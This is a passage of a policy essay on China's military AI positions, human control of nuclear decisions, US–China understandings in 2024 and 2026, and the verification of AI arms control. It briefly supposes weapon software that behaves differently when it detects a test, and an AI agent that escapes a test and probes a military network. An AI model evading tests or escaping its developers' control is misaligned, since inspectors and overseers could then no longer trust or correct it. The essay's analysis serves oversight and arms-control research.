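The Lieber Institute calls Beijing's stance "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk". Because it requires all five features at once, China's position excludes a wide range of autonomous weapons, many of which the country is developing. Some of the excluded weapons could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. The institute adds that the remaining human role is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each attack.

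The threshold for the ban is so high that even a traditional anti-personnel mine does not meet it. The mine is lethal, nobody controls it once it is buried, nobody can deactivate it remotely, and it explodes whether a child or an enemy steps on it. But it does not learn, so it lacks one of the five features. A designer could also exempt a far more advanced weapon simply by adding a radio receiver that accepts an order to stop.

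The requirement of indiscriminate killing narrows the ban further. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. A weapon with all five features kills regardless of its target, so the protocol would ban only weapons that are already illegal to use. Armies would not have much reason to want such a weapon anyway, since it could attack its owners and nobody could stop it. The protocol could still add a ban on transfers, and perhaps some stigma, as the protocol on blinding lasers did.

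China reserves prohibition for weapons with all five features and leaves the measures for acceptable ones to each government. It can answer critics of this ban that it also requires acceptable autonomous weapons to be always under human control and open to suspension at any time. On paper, that condition is stricter than the American one. The swarm in the valley would be illegal if the rule prohibited every weapon that failed this condition. Outsiders can see little of how China applies the measures to its own forces because, as the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* observes, it does not publish detailed procedures for the legal review of new weapons. Read literally, the condition would also exclude ordinary homing missiles, which nobody can call back after launch. China presumably did not intend this, so the condition's intended scope is harder to determine.

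A second reply is that the CCW could pass only a narrow ban. Russia opposes any new prohibition, and the United States prefers guidelines. States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 partly because few armies had invested in them. A first protocol could create the legal category, and later meetings could widen it, as the CCW's parties did with their rules on mines in 1996. China left room for this in 2022 when it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. The strategy is reasonable, and American policy also bans none of the three systems in the table. But China has gained credit since 2018 for supporting a ban, while the United States does not present its policy as one.

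The criticism of the ban is largely right. The reply is strongest on the conditions for acceptable weapons, which would matter a good deal if other states could hold China to them. China could fix most of the ban's weakness by dropping indiscriminate killing and evolution from its list of criteria for unacceptable weapons. The ban would then cover any lethal weapon that works without human control and cannot be stopped, which includes a swarm that cannot be recalled but not a munition that can. This change would turn China's 2021 request into a prohibition.

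## Human decisions on nuclear weapons and major operations

The Geneva talks concern weapons that an army might use hundreds of times a day. The question of human control is simpler for nuclear weapons, because only a handful of people can order a launch and nobody can call the missiles back. In the United States, the president alone makes that decision. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Leaders do not want to hand this power to a machine, so they give up almost nothing by promising to keep it.

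They also have a reason to want the same promise from their rivals. A government that suspects that a rival's system can launch missiles by itself may put its own missiles on higher alert. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. According to most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step before a launch.

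### Software before the decision

AI can influence a nuclear decision even when a human makes it. Suppose a satellite detects heat from several points in a rival's territory. One AI program classifies whether the heat comes from missiles, and a second combines that result with radar data to predict where the missiles will land. A third searches intelligence reports for other signs of an attack, such as submarines leaving port. A fourth lists possible responses and estimates how many people each would kill. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and checks and briefings take up much of that time. The leader might have ten minutes to decide and no independent way to check whether the first program was right.

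Something similar happened in September 1983 with much cruder technology. A Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. In a paper on the risks of military AI, the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) notes that human judgment averted some of the most dangerous warning failures of the Cold War. An officer in Petrov's place today might find it harder to overrule an AI system that was usually right and gave evidence for its conclusions. Developers would also have trained it largely on simulations, since there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

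AI might also help. Better software might have recognised the sunlight, and faster analysis could give a leader more of the ten minutes to think. For this reason, an essay from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, treats AI's capacity to process data as both a benefit and a risk. It recommends writing human oversight of nuclear decisions into US law. Congress had taken a step towards this in December 2024 by including a statement of policy in the annual defence act.

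Governments agree less about AI's role in the steps before a nuclear launch than about the launch itself. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing in June 2026 that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). But General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders with nuclear decisions as long as it never made them. Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said this was the issue he most wanted the United States and China to take up.

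Software unconnected to nuclear command could also start a crisis. CNAS pointed out in 2022 that shipboard defence systems might fire in a naval confrontation without a human decision, though nuclear command in both countries still required one.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the annual Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that states should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2024), which reproduces both statements, describes this as the first time the two presidents had discussed AI's military role. The remarks by Xi that it quotes from Xinhua concern other matters, mainly a smooth transition to the next American administration and long-term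 coexistence.

The second sentence is close to what China had asked of all countries in its 2021 position paper and its 2023 AI initiative. The first was new between the two governments, but it required neither to change what it was doing.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, committing the United States to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover at least some of the work done by warning and analysis programs. The Lima statement leaves those programs out, so a state could automate every step before the president's decision and still comply. The UN General Assembly has since voted on that wider question.

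The leaders also did not define control or say how either side would show that it was keeping its word. Four months earlier, China had suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan, so officials had no obvious forum for working out these details. CNAS analyst Stokes (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi bring in the other nuclear powers and have their governments work out implementation and verification. France and Britain had already made similar statements. Russia was not party to the Lima understanding.

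### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" by SI, and that it should never carry out "major military actions" autonomously. SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent later rephrased this as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

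The Chinese account is different. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump agreed, and it does not mention military decisions.

| Account | What it covers | What people must do | Form |
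|---|---|---|---|
| White House, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep "human control" | Written statement on behalf of both leaders |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Any military decision by AI, and the launch of major operations | Be "involved" | Television interview |
| Xinhua, November 2026 | AI in general | Keep "human control" | Written report of Xi's own remarks |

No joint text on military AI had appeared by early December. The one joint document from Shenzhen is a declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin made the same day. Its four points, as printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI. At first it was unclear whether all three leaders or only the Chinese side had issued the declaration, a doubt that the Guardian raised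 that day and HotNews' *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* cites.

Trump's remarks suggest the conversation was general. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits on super intelligence. When asked what the minimum would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (張涵語, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) lists no defence minister or general from either side among the officials at the table. Two governments would not usually settle limits on military operations without such officials present, though they could have agreed on a principle and left the details to others.

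Xi may also have used "human control" to mean keeping AI models from escaping their developers' control. In the rules China has proposed for weapons, the phrase means that people can suspend a weapon. But in Shenzhen it followed a reference to safety risks, and Chinese state media have lately discussed models that escape. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports an October post by a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, which said that both governments would need to know at once if a model escaped. At the White House in September, Xi had also called for AI to stay "under human control", and an American official linked the remarks to Chinese doubts about whether either government could contain the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

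So Bessent may have been describing a rule for armies and Xi a rule for laboratories. The two rules are compatible, and Beijing has little reason to disown Bessent's version, since it has called for human control of weapons at all times in its white papers. But the evidence that China accepted a specific military commitment in Shenzhen comes only from the American side.

### "Major" and "involved"

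Bessent's first formula applies to "any" military decision, while the others apply only to "major" ones. Read strictly, the first would cover a warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, which American policy allows. Washington has presumably not given up such guns, so the captain who switches one on must count as "involved". So would a commander who releases a swarm of drones that nobody can recall. On that reading, the formula excludes hardly anything that armies do now, because people still start every operation.

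"Major" is just as loose. If it refers to scale, it would cover an invasion or a campaign of air strikes but not a single shot, even one with serious consequences. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and China held the American crew for eleven days. If one side's drone shot down the other's crewed aircraft today, the consequences could be enormous. Defining the term by an action's effects would come closer to what worries both governments, but a commander cannot always foresee the consequences. A list would be easier to apply, and might include attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, warning satellites, command centres, crewed ships and aircraft, and home territory.

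The word "launched" narrows the rule further. A general could approve an air campaign, and software could then choose the targets without breaking the rule.

A person can be involved in very different ways:

- deciding on each strike, with enough time and information to refuse it;
- approving a plan in advance, including the area and the kinds of target;
- watching the operation, with the power to stop it;
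- pressing a button when the software recommends it.

Only the first resembles what most people would imagine on hearing the promise. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of people to kill in Gaza. Human operators approved the strikes, but the article argues that they could not keep full control. The need for speed pushes armies towards the weaker forms of human involvement. CNAS (2021) describes the fear that combat will become too fast for people to direct, which Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". An army that expects this has a reason to define human involvement loosely, especially if it thinks its rival will do the same.

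American and Chinese experts have already run into this problem. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided that each side needed to write its own glossary so the other could understand its terms. A year before Shenzhen, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that they had still not agreed on a common glossary. The Chinese experts had begun to spell out "meaningful human control", but the American terms did not include it.

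Members of the dialogue, such as Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, have also written policy papers that pair American and Chinese authors. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* paired American and Chinese views on steps the two governments could take around acceptable uses of AI in national security. Sorting uses is a better starting point than Bessent's adjective, because the same software may be harmless when it plans fuel deliveries and dangerous when it ranks targets near a missile base. Unofficial authors can try out definitions that officials would hesitate to put in writing. But neither government has to respond, and the presidents met two months later without discussing definitions.

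### A dialogue about something else

The official US–China dialogue on AI is a possible place to settle such questions. Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements were nearly the same, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* show. The main difference was the name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry kept "artificial intelligence" and said that it "respects the US side's wording". The matching announcements make this agreement much firmer than the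 one Bessent described in November.

The US-China dialogue on AI is mostly about civilian technology. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. China had similar hopes. A Chinese negotiator cited by CCTV wanted the November round to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what happens if it fails to do so. None of these plans, which Lianhe Zaobao reports, concerns targeting or the launch of operations.

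The incident channel could still matter to the armed forces. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and began probing a Chinese air base's network, a quick message might persuade Chinese officials that the probing was an accident. Aalok Mehta, an AI specialist at the think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that such a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it.

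The two governments are handling military communication separately. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though the Chinese summary gave few details. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability, United Daily News reports. A rule on major operations would fit better in either the memorandum or the action plan than in talks led by a finance ministry. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two sides define "strategic stability" differently, so the term may not help much.

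Trump's resistance to AI regulation is another obstacle. He told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But a rule on who launches operations need not slow research, a point Bessent made when he told CNBC that it had nothing to do with competition.

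### Two governments or all of them?

The GSI points towards rules that all states make together, and private understandings between two presidents look like the opposite.

Chinese officials see no contradiction between talks with Washington and UN leadership on AI governance. On 28 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same answer he said the UN should have the central role in governing AI. The CCTV account likewise said the talks should let more countries be heard. The 2021 position paper gives this view some support, since it asks for restraint from all countries but "especially major countries", and two armed forces can reduce a danger fastest if it arises mainly between them.

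Others in China are less concerned with universality. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at Geiss's lecture that China and the United States should lead the rule-making as the dominant AI powers rather than wait for Europe. His approach is practical, but it would leave other countries little to do except accept the result, which is hard to reconcile with the sovereign equality that Chinese diplomats defend in Geneva.

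Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for the official Chinese view. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration remained bilateral until all five permanent members of the Security Council adopted its wording in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). A bilateral statement can therefore spread to other states, though this one took 36 years to do so and did not limit any weapons.

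The five nuclear-weapon states could adopt the Lima sentence in the same way. France and Britain have already made similar promises, so only Russia would have to be persuaded. Putin was with Trump and Xi on 19 November when they repeated the 1985 formula and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They could have added a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions to the same paragraph. Xi had agreed to one two years earlier, and China would have lost nothing by proposing it again, this time to both Russia and the United States.

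## Verification and transparency

Neither the Lima statement nor the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen gives either government a way to check the other's compliance. Critics of China's proposals on military AI often complain that nobody could verify whether Beijing was complying. The strength of that complaint depends on what outsiders could verify if governments let them, and on whether the critics' own governments would accept inspectors.

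Verification, transparency and confidence-building measures can all reassure a rival, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a government promises that one model of its attack drone will never fire without a person's approval. Verification would mean that other parties check this. *AI Verification*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the term for AI as determining whether countries' systems comply with treaty obligations. Transparency would mean that the government publishes information of its choosing about the drone, such as its training manual, and readers have to decide whether to believe it. A confidence-building measure is a practical step that makes accidents and misreadings less likely, such as advance notice of an exercise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that such measures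 rely on openness and cooperation and do not limit anyone's weapons.

In a legal review, a government's own lawyers decide whether the law of war would allow it to use a weapon. China joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1983, and Article 36 of the protocol requires this review for every new weapon. A state need not share the result with anyone, so a rival may learn nothing from even a strict review. AI also makes the review harder. Lawyers approve a weapon partly on how it behaved in tests, and GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that AI threatens the role of predictability in such assessments. A system that keeps learning, or receives a new model every month, may no longer match the version they approved.

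Arms control agreements often lack verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar et al., 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much checking they involve. At the strictest level, an independent body with a right of access confirms what states report. Below that, states report on themselves, or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, with no inspections since 2020. An unverified rule on military AI would therefore be ordinary, and China's failure to propose inspections is weak evidence of bad faith.

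### One drone and one promise

Cold War inspectors mostly counted and measured things. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked from outside like the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts distinguished the two with a detector that measured the neutrons their warheads gave off, a reading Moscow could not change by order.

Suppose an inspector has to confirm a state's promise that a person will approve each attack by a drone. The inspector opens the drone and finds a camera, a small computer, a radio and a warhead. These parts don't show whether the state is keeping its promise, because the same weapon could attack under remote control or on its own, as a 2024 article in Lawfare points out. Counting the computers would not help, because their chips are also used in cameras and farm machinery. An article on the aviation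 site FlightGlobal adds that a software change would be enough to make existing armed drones fully autonomous, so a state could export them legally and the buyer could alter them afterwards.

If an inspector asks for a drone's software, the owner has good reason to refuse. The code and the model would show which vehicles the drone recognises, from how far away, and perhaps what kind of camouflage defeats it. CNAS (2022) identifies this as a general obstacle to arms control, since transparency that reassures a rival may also expose weaknesses in one's own forces. Even if the owner handed over the files, the inspector would need proof that the drones in the field run the same version. The model would also be hard to interpret, because a neural network is mostly a very long list of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to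 produce evidence that all experts would accept.

A test flight may not show whether a drone can attack without a human operator. An inspector could cut the radio link and put an old tank in front of the drone to see whether it attacks, but software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years: their software reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test.

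Even an accurate inspection could be out of date by the next morning, because a software update can change a whole drone fleet or an AI-run THAAD battery. Cheating on a missile treaty meant building missiles, which took months and required factories that satellites could watch. To rule out a software update, inspectors would need constant access to every drone, including in wartime, and no army would allow that.

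Checking what a drone did is easier than checking what it could do. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes verification after the event, drawing on the forensic methods that investigators already use on captured and crashed drones. An older proposal, from a 2013 working paper on compliance measures for a ban, would have armies keep proof of human control. The paper was written by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons and are not connected to the Red Cross. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) cites it in reply to the common objection that states would never let foreigners inspect their software. The Lawfare article also favours secure records.

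Under such a scheme, the control station could record the picture the operator saw and the moment of approval. A program would compute a short code from the record, and the code would be different if anyone later changed a single character. The army would send the code to an international body that day and keep the record itself. If another state alleged that a drone had attacked without approval, the army would hand over that one record, and the body would recompute the code to confirm that nobody had edited it. The army could therefore keep most of its secrets. The record would also show whether the officer took two minutes or two seconds to approve the strike, which no treaty definition of human control can establish.

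The code proves that nobody has altered the record since the army submitted it, but a dishonest army could have faked the record or left out an attack before submitting it. The scheme can also verify only rules about how weapons are used. It would not help with the September 2026 definition, which on the chair's reading depends on what a weapon can do, because records of approved strikes cannot show that a drone is unable to fire without approval.

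Records would be useful even without an accusation of cheating. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, and the Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Tefera and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that identified a likely cause in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, which had processed out-of-date data listing the site as a military compound. Journalists could find that much, but only the military's own records can show what the officers looked at before they approved the strike.

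### What the Chinese documents contain

The 2021 position paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not mention verification, and neither do the principles and priorities of the ministry's GSI Concept Paper or China's 2022 working paper. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper asks for verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but its subsection on military AI does not. The table gives the closest thing to a check in each of these texts and in China's reply to the UN's request for views on military AI, published as the ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025).

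| Document | Nearest thing to a check | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 position paper | States ensure that new weapons comply with the law and set up an "accountability mechanism" | Each state |
| 2022 working paper | Risk measures for "acceptable" weapons; workshops and exchanges of practice | Each state, with others invited to the exchanges |
| GSI Concept Paper, 2023 | "Communication and exchange" and an international mechanism | Not specified |
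| UN submission, April 2025 | A "testing and assessment system" based on levels of risk | Not specified; each state regulates itself |
| Working paper, November 2025 | National reports; exchange of information on policy and law enforcement | Each state |
| White paper, November 2025 | A "quality control system" and a "risk response mechanism" | Not specified, apparently each state |
| White paper, June 2026 | None in its one sentence on military AI | – |

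The texts contain a fair amount of self-regulation and some voluntary exchange, but they give states no way to find out whether another state is breaking a rule. In 2022 China expressly left the "implementation mechanism" to each state. The testing system in the 2025 submission is the most promising proposal, because a test that several states agreed on could later become the basis of an inspection. But the ministry does not propose that anyone test another country's weapons, and in the next sentence it leaves regulation to each state according to its "national conditions".

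China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" weapons would have no inspectors. Its model, the protocol on blinding lasers, has no inspections or complaints procedure but has held up reasonably well. Armies have little use for the weapons that China would ban, so its ban could probably survive without checks too. China's more demanding rule, that people must always be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon, does need checks, because an army under heavy jamming would be strongly tempted to break it.

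The "universal international regime" of 2021 and the "international mechanism" of 2023 could in principle include verification, and China has not rejected verification for AI. But it has not raised the subject in five years, although it has readily done so for other weapons.

### China's record with inspectors

China accepts more inspections of its chemical industry than any other country. According to the 2025 white paper, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had made 701 visits to China by the end of 2024, 508 of them to civilian plants. The total is high partly because the industry is large, and China also declares the most facilities. Still, the visits show that Beijing will accept foreign inspectors at commercially sensitive sites when a treaty applies to everyone and bans the weapon outright. The strongest tool in the Chemical Weapons Convention is the "challenge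 inspection", which one member can demand at a site in another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)*, a study of how states could check compliance with rules on large AI systems, notes that no state has ever used it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. In the white paper, China calls for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". States were close to agreeing on one in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. China risks little by supporting a protocol while Washington objects, so it is hard to know how it would behave if states were ready to adopt one. An army today would make almost exactly the same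 arguments against inspections of its AI as American officials made in 2001.

In outer space, China prefers to agree on the rule first and leave verification until later. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. The draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol. The two governments had argued that a reliable verification system would be very expensive and technically difficult, and that insisting on one would delay the treaty. The United States criticised this gap and objected that the draft would let states keep building ground-based missiles that can destroy satellites, a capability China had demonstrated in 2007. The United States did not propose a verification plan of its own, and in 2008 it told other delegations that no ban on space weapons could be effectively verified.

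China is most secretive about its nuclear forces and does not publish the number of its warheads. The Pentagon puts the number at about 600, and American intelligence expects roughly 1,000 by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). In its white paper, China says that each state should decide on nuclear transparency voluntarily, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. It points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to its white papers. It also notified other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

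Beijing has a serious reason to keep the numbers and locations of its nuclear weapons secret. The United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads and could lose many of them and still retaliate. A smaller force like China's depends more on hiding, so disclosing these details would help an enemy plan a first strike. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists explains that Chinese officials have seen many risk-reduction measures as harmful for this reason. Rust also reports an argument by Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University that China may become more willing to take part in such measures as it grows more confident that its weapons would survive an attack.

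China also distrusts the politics of inspections. In the white paper, it complains of "political manipulations" over chemical weapons. But it wants the largest nuclear powers to make "verifiable" cuts, and it supports a non-discriminatory, internationally verifiable treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons. So China objects more to checks that would expose a force it considers weaker than to verification itself.

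China's case for nuclear secrecy applies only partly to military AI. A country that explained how its drone swarms recognise tanks would help an enemy deceive them, so some details need protecting. But software, unlike a small nuclear arsenal, does not have to be hidden to survive a first strike, and it is far from clear that China is the weaker side in drones. By China's own standards, openness about intentions is also a poor substitute for verification. When Seoul and Washington said that their missile defence radar was there only because of North Korea, Beijing still wanted to know what the radar could detect.

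### Does the West want verification?

The common view that Western governments want verification and China does not comes from nuclear arms control, where it has a good deal of truth. American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors visited each other's missile bases for about three decades. China has never let foreign inspectors count its warheads. European governments also accepted inspections of their tanks and aircraft under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares to the nuclear agreements.

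It is much less true elsewhere. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol, and a 1998 US law allows the president to refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. According to the Lawfare article, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded in 2021 that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The commission did recommend research on ways to verify future agreements.

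The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the main Western-led text. The United States launched it at the first REAIM summit in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, including Ukraine, which listed its endorsement in a 2025 submission to the UN. Endorsing states undertake to provide testing, training and oversight, carry out legal reviews, define each system's uses clearly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise that their own defence personnel can audit how the systems were built.

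Endorsing states set up three working groups to develop the declaration's principles. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, written to support Canada's leadership of the accountability group, interprets the undertaking that personnel "exercise appropriate care" as a call for conscious decisions about a particular system in a particular setting, taking account of the commander's training and knowledge of the target. This guidance is useful for a military academy and more detailed than anything in the 2021 position paper, but it would not let Canada verify the United States' conduct, let alone China's. The declaration and the Chinese papers are nearly the same on verification. GIGA judges the declaration insufficient.

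American policy has since moved further from outside scrutiny. In December 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution whose main practical step was three days of informal exchanges on military AI. The resolution passed with 167 votes (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association links such votes to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. In September 2026 American and Russian diplomats removed words from the Geneva text, including "traceability", the property that an outside investigator would most need. Trump had told the General Assembly a year earlier that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but Washington has not proposed any way to verify AI itself.

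European governments have come closer to proposing verification, but their proposals are limited. In 2017 France and Germany suggested that states exchange information about their weapon reviews and set up a committee of technical experts to follow developments. Such a committee might grow into an inspectorate, but as proposed it would have had no power to investigate. In 2022 seven European governments proposed two tiers of rules and left each state to ensure its own compliance. Bruun and colleagues list eleven priorities for future talks that governments put to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. These include transparency and confidence-building measures and the promotion of national regulation, but not verification. Proposals that would verify an army's conduct have come mostly from academics.

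China is nevertheless less transparent than the West. Anyone can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and see which officials must approve what, and American journalists and members of Congress can ask whether they did. China publishes nothing comparable, and its press does not investigate the PLA. Foreign governments therefore learn more about American practice than Chinese practice, though they have no right to inspect either.

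### What researchers think outsiders could check

Research on verifying AI has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it concerns large models and the data centres that train them. Because training a very capable model takes thousands of specialised chips, an agreement could set a limit on computing and require states to account for every large group of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares ways to enforce such a limit, including chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls.

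An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre still does not know what they are computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* observes that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace there, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium. To let inspectors check training, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals, along with a list of the data used. An inspector would then pick a stretch of training at random, repeat the computation and see whether it produces the next saved copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* says this method still needs research and development. The method would also verify only the training that the developer declared.

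To find undeclared work, inspectors could record all the data going into and out of a data centre, but each side would suspect the other's recording equipment of spying or of being rigged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes a way to record the data without a processor that both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence of how a state used its computing power, and inspectors would still have to work out from it whether the state complied.

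Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* finds some promise in capping the speed at which groups of chips exchange data. Chips under such a cap can run a finished model but are very inefficient at training a large one. Other designs would put a licence in the chip that a regulator would renew periodically. Without renewal, the chip would slow down or halt. Cloud companies already use a weaker form of the technology to prove to customers what software is running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that the gap between this and a version able to resist a government that physically holds the chip "remains substantial but is narrowing". Achieving high physical security could take several years.

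These methods could probably detect a large and careless violation, given enough inspectors and several years of engineering. But they verify limits on training, and neither China nor the United States has offered to limit the training of military models. They would do little to verify the promises that governments have made. The model that steers a drone can be small enough to train on a university's equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which a cheap weapon is likely to use. A promise that only people will decide on nuclear use has even less to do with data centres, and no government would let a rival examine its command system to confirm it.

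Armies have a more basic objection to licences in chips, since no commander wants equipment that a foreign regulator can switch off in a war. China's reaction to a much milder proposal suggests that it would object too. After American legislators proposed that exported AI chips should report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door. Nvidia said it did not. *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside sovereignty and commercial friction to consider only technical feasibility. That is a sensible limit on its scope, but for weapons these issues may well be the larger part of the problem.

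Less research deals directly with weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* recommends international protocols for validating autonomous weapons, to catch systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that an enemy can fool. It does not propose a single standard of human oversight for all such weapons. Its approach is similar to the testing system in China's 2025 submission. States could agree on how to test a targeting model, run the tests themselves and publish a summary without sharing the model. Other states would have to trust the results, but a government that published false ones would take a risk it avoids by publishing nothing.

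Tefera and colleagues argue that the most durable inspection systems arose when rivals had a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Governments do not seem to see drones this way. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures in the meantime. China could offer one by publishing its procedure for the legal review of new weapons, including who can reject a system and whether a software update requires a fresh review. Publishing the procedure would not reveal how any weapon works, and it would fit China's stated position that openness about policies is the most important kind of transparency.

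## China's military AI measured against its principles

No foreign inspector can examine China's military software, so outsiders judge it by what the PLA writes, buys and displays. All of this evidence is skewed. Officers write about the military they hope to have, public tenders leave out secret projects, and state television broadcasts successful tests. The evidence therefore shows what the PLA wants more clearly than what it has.

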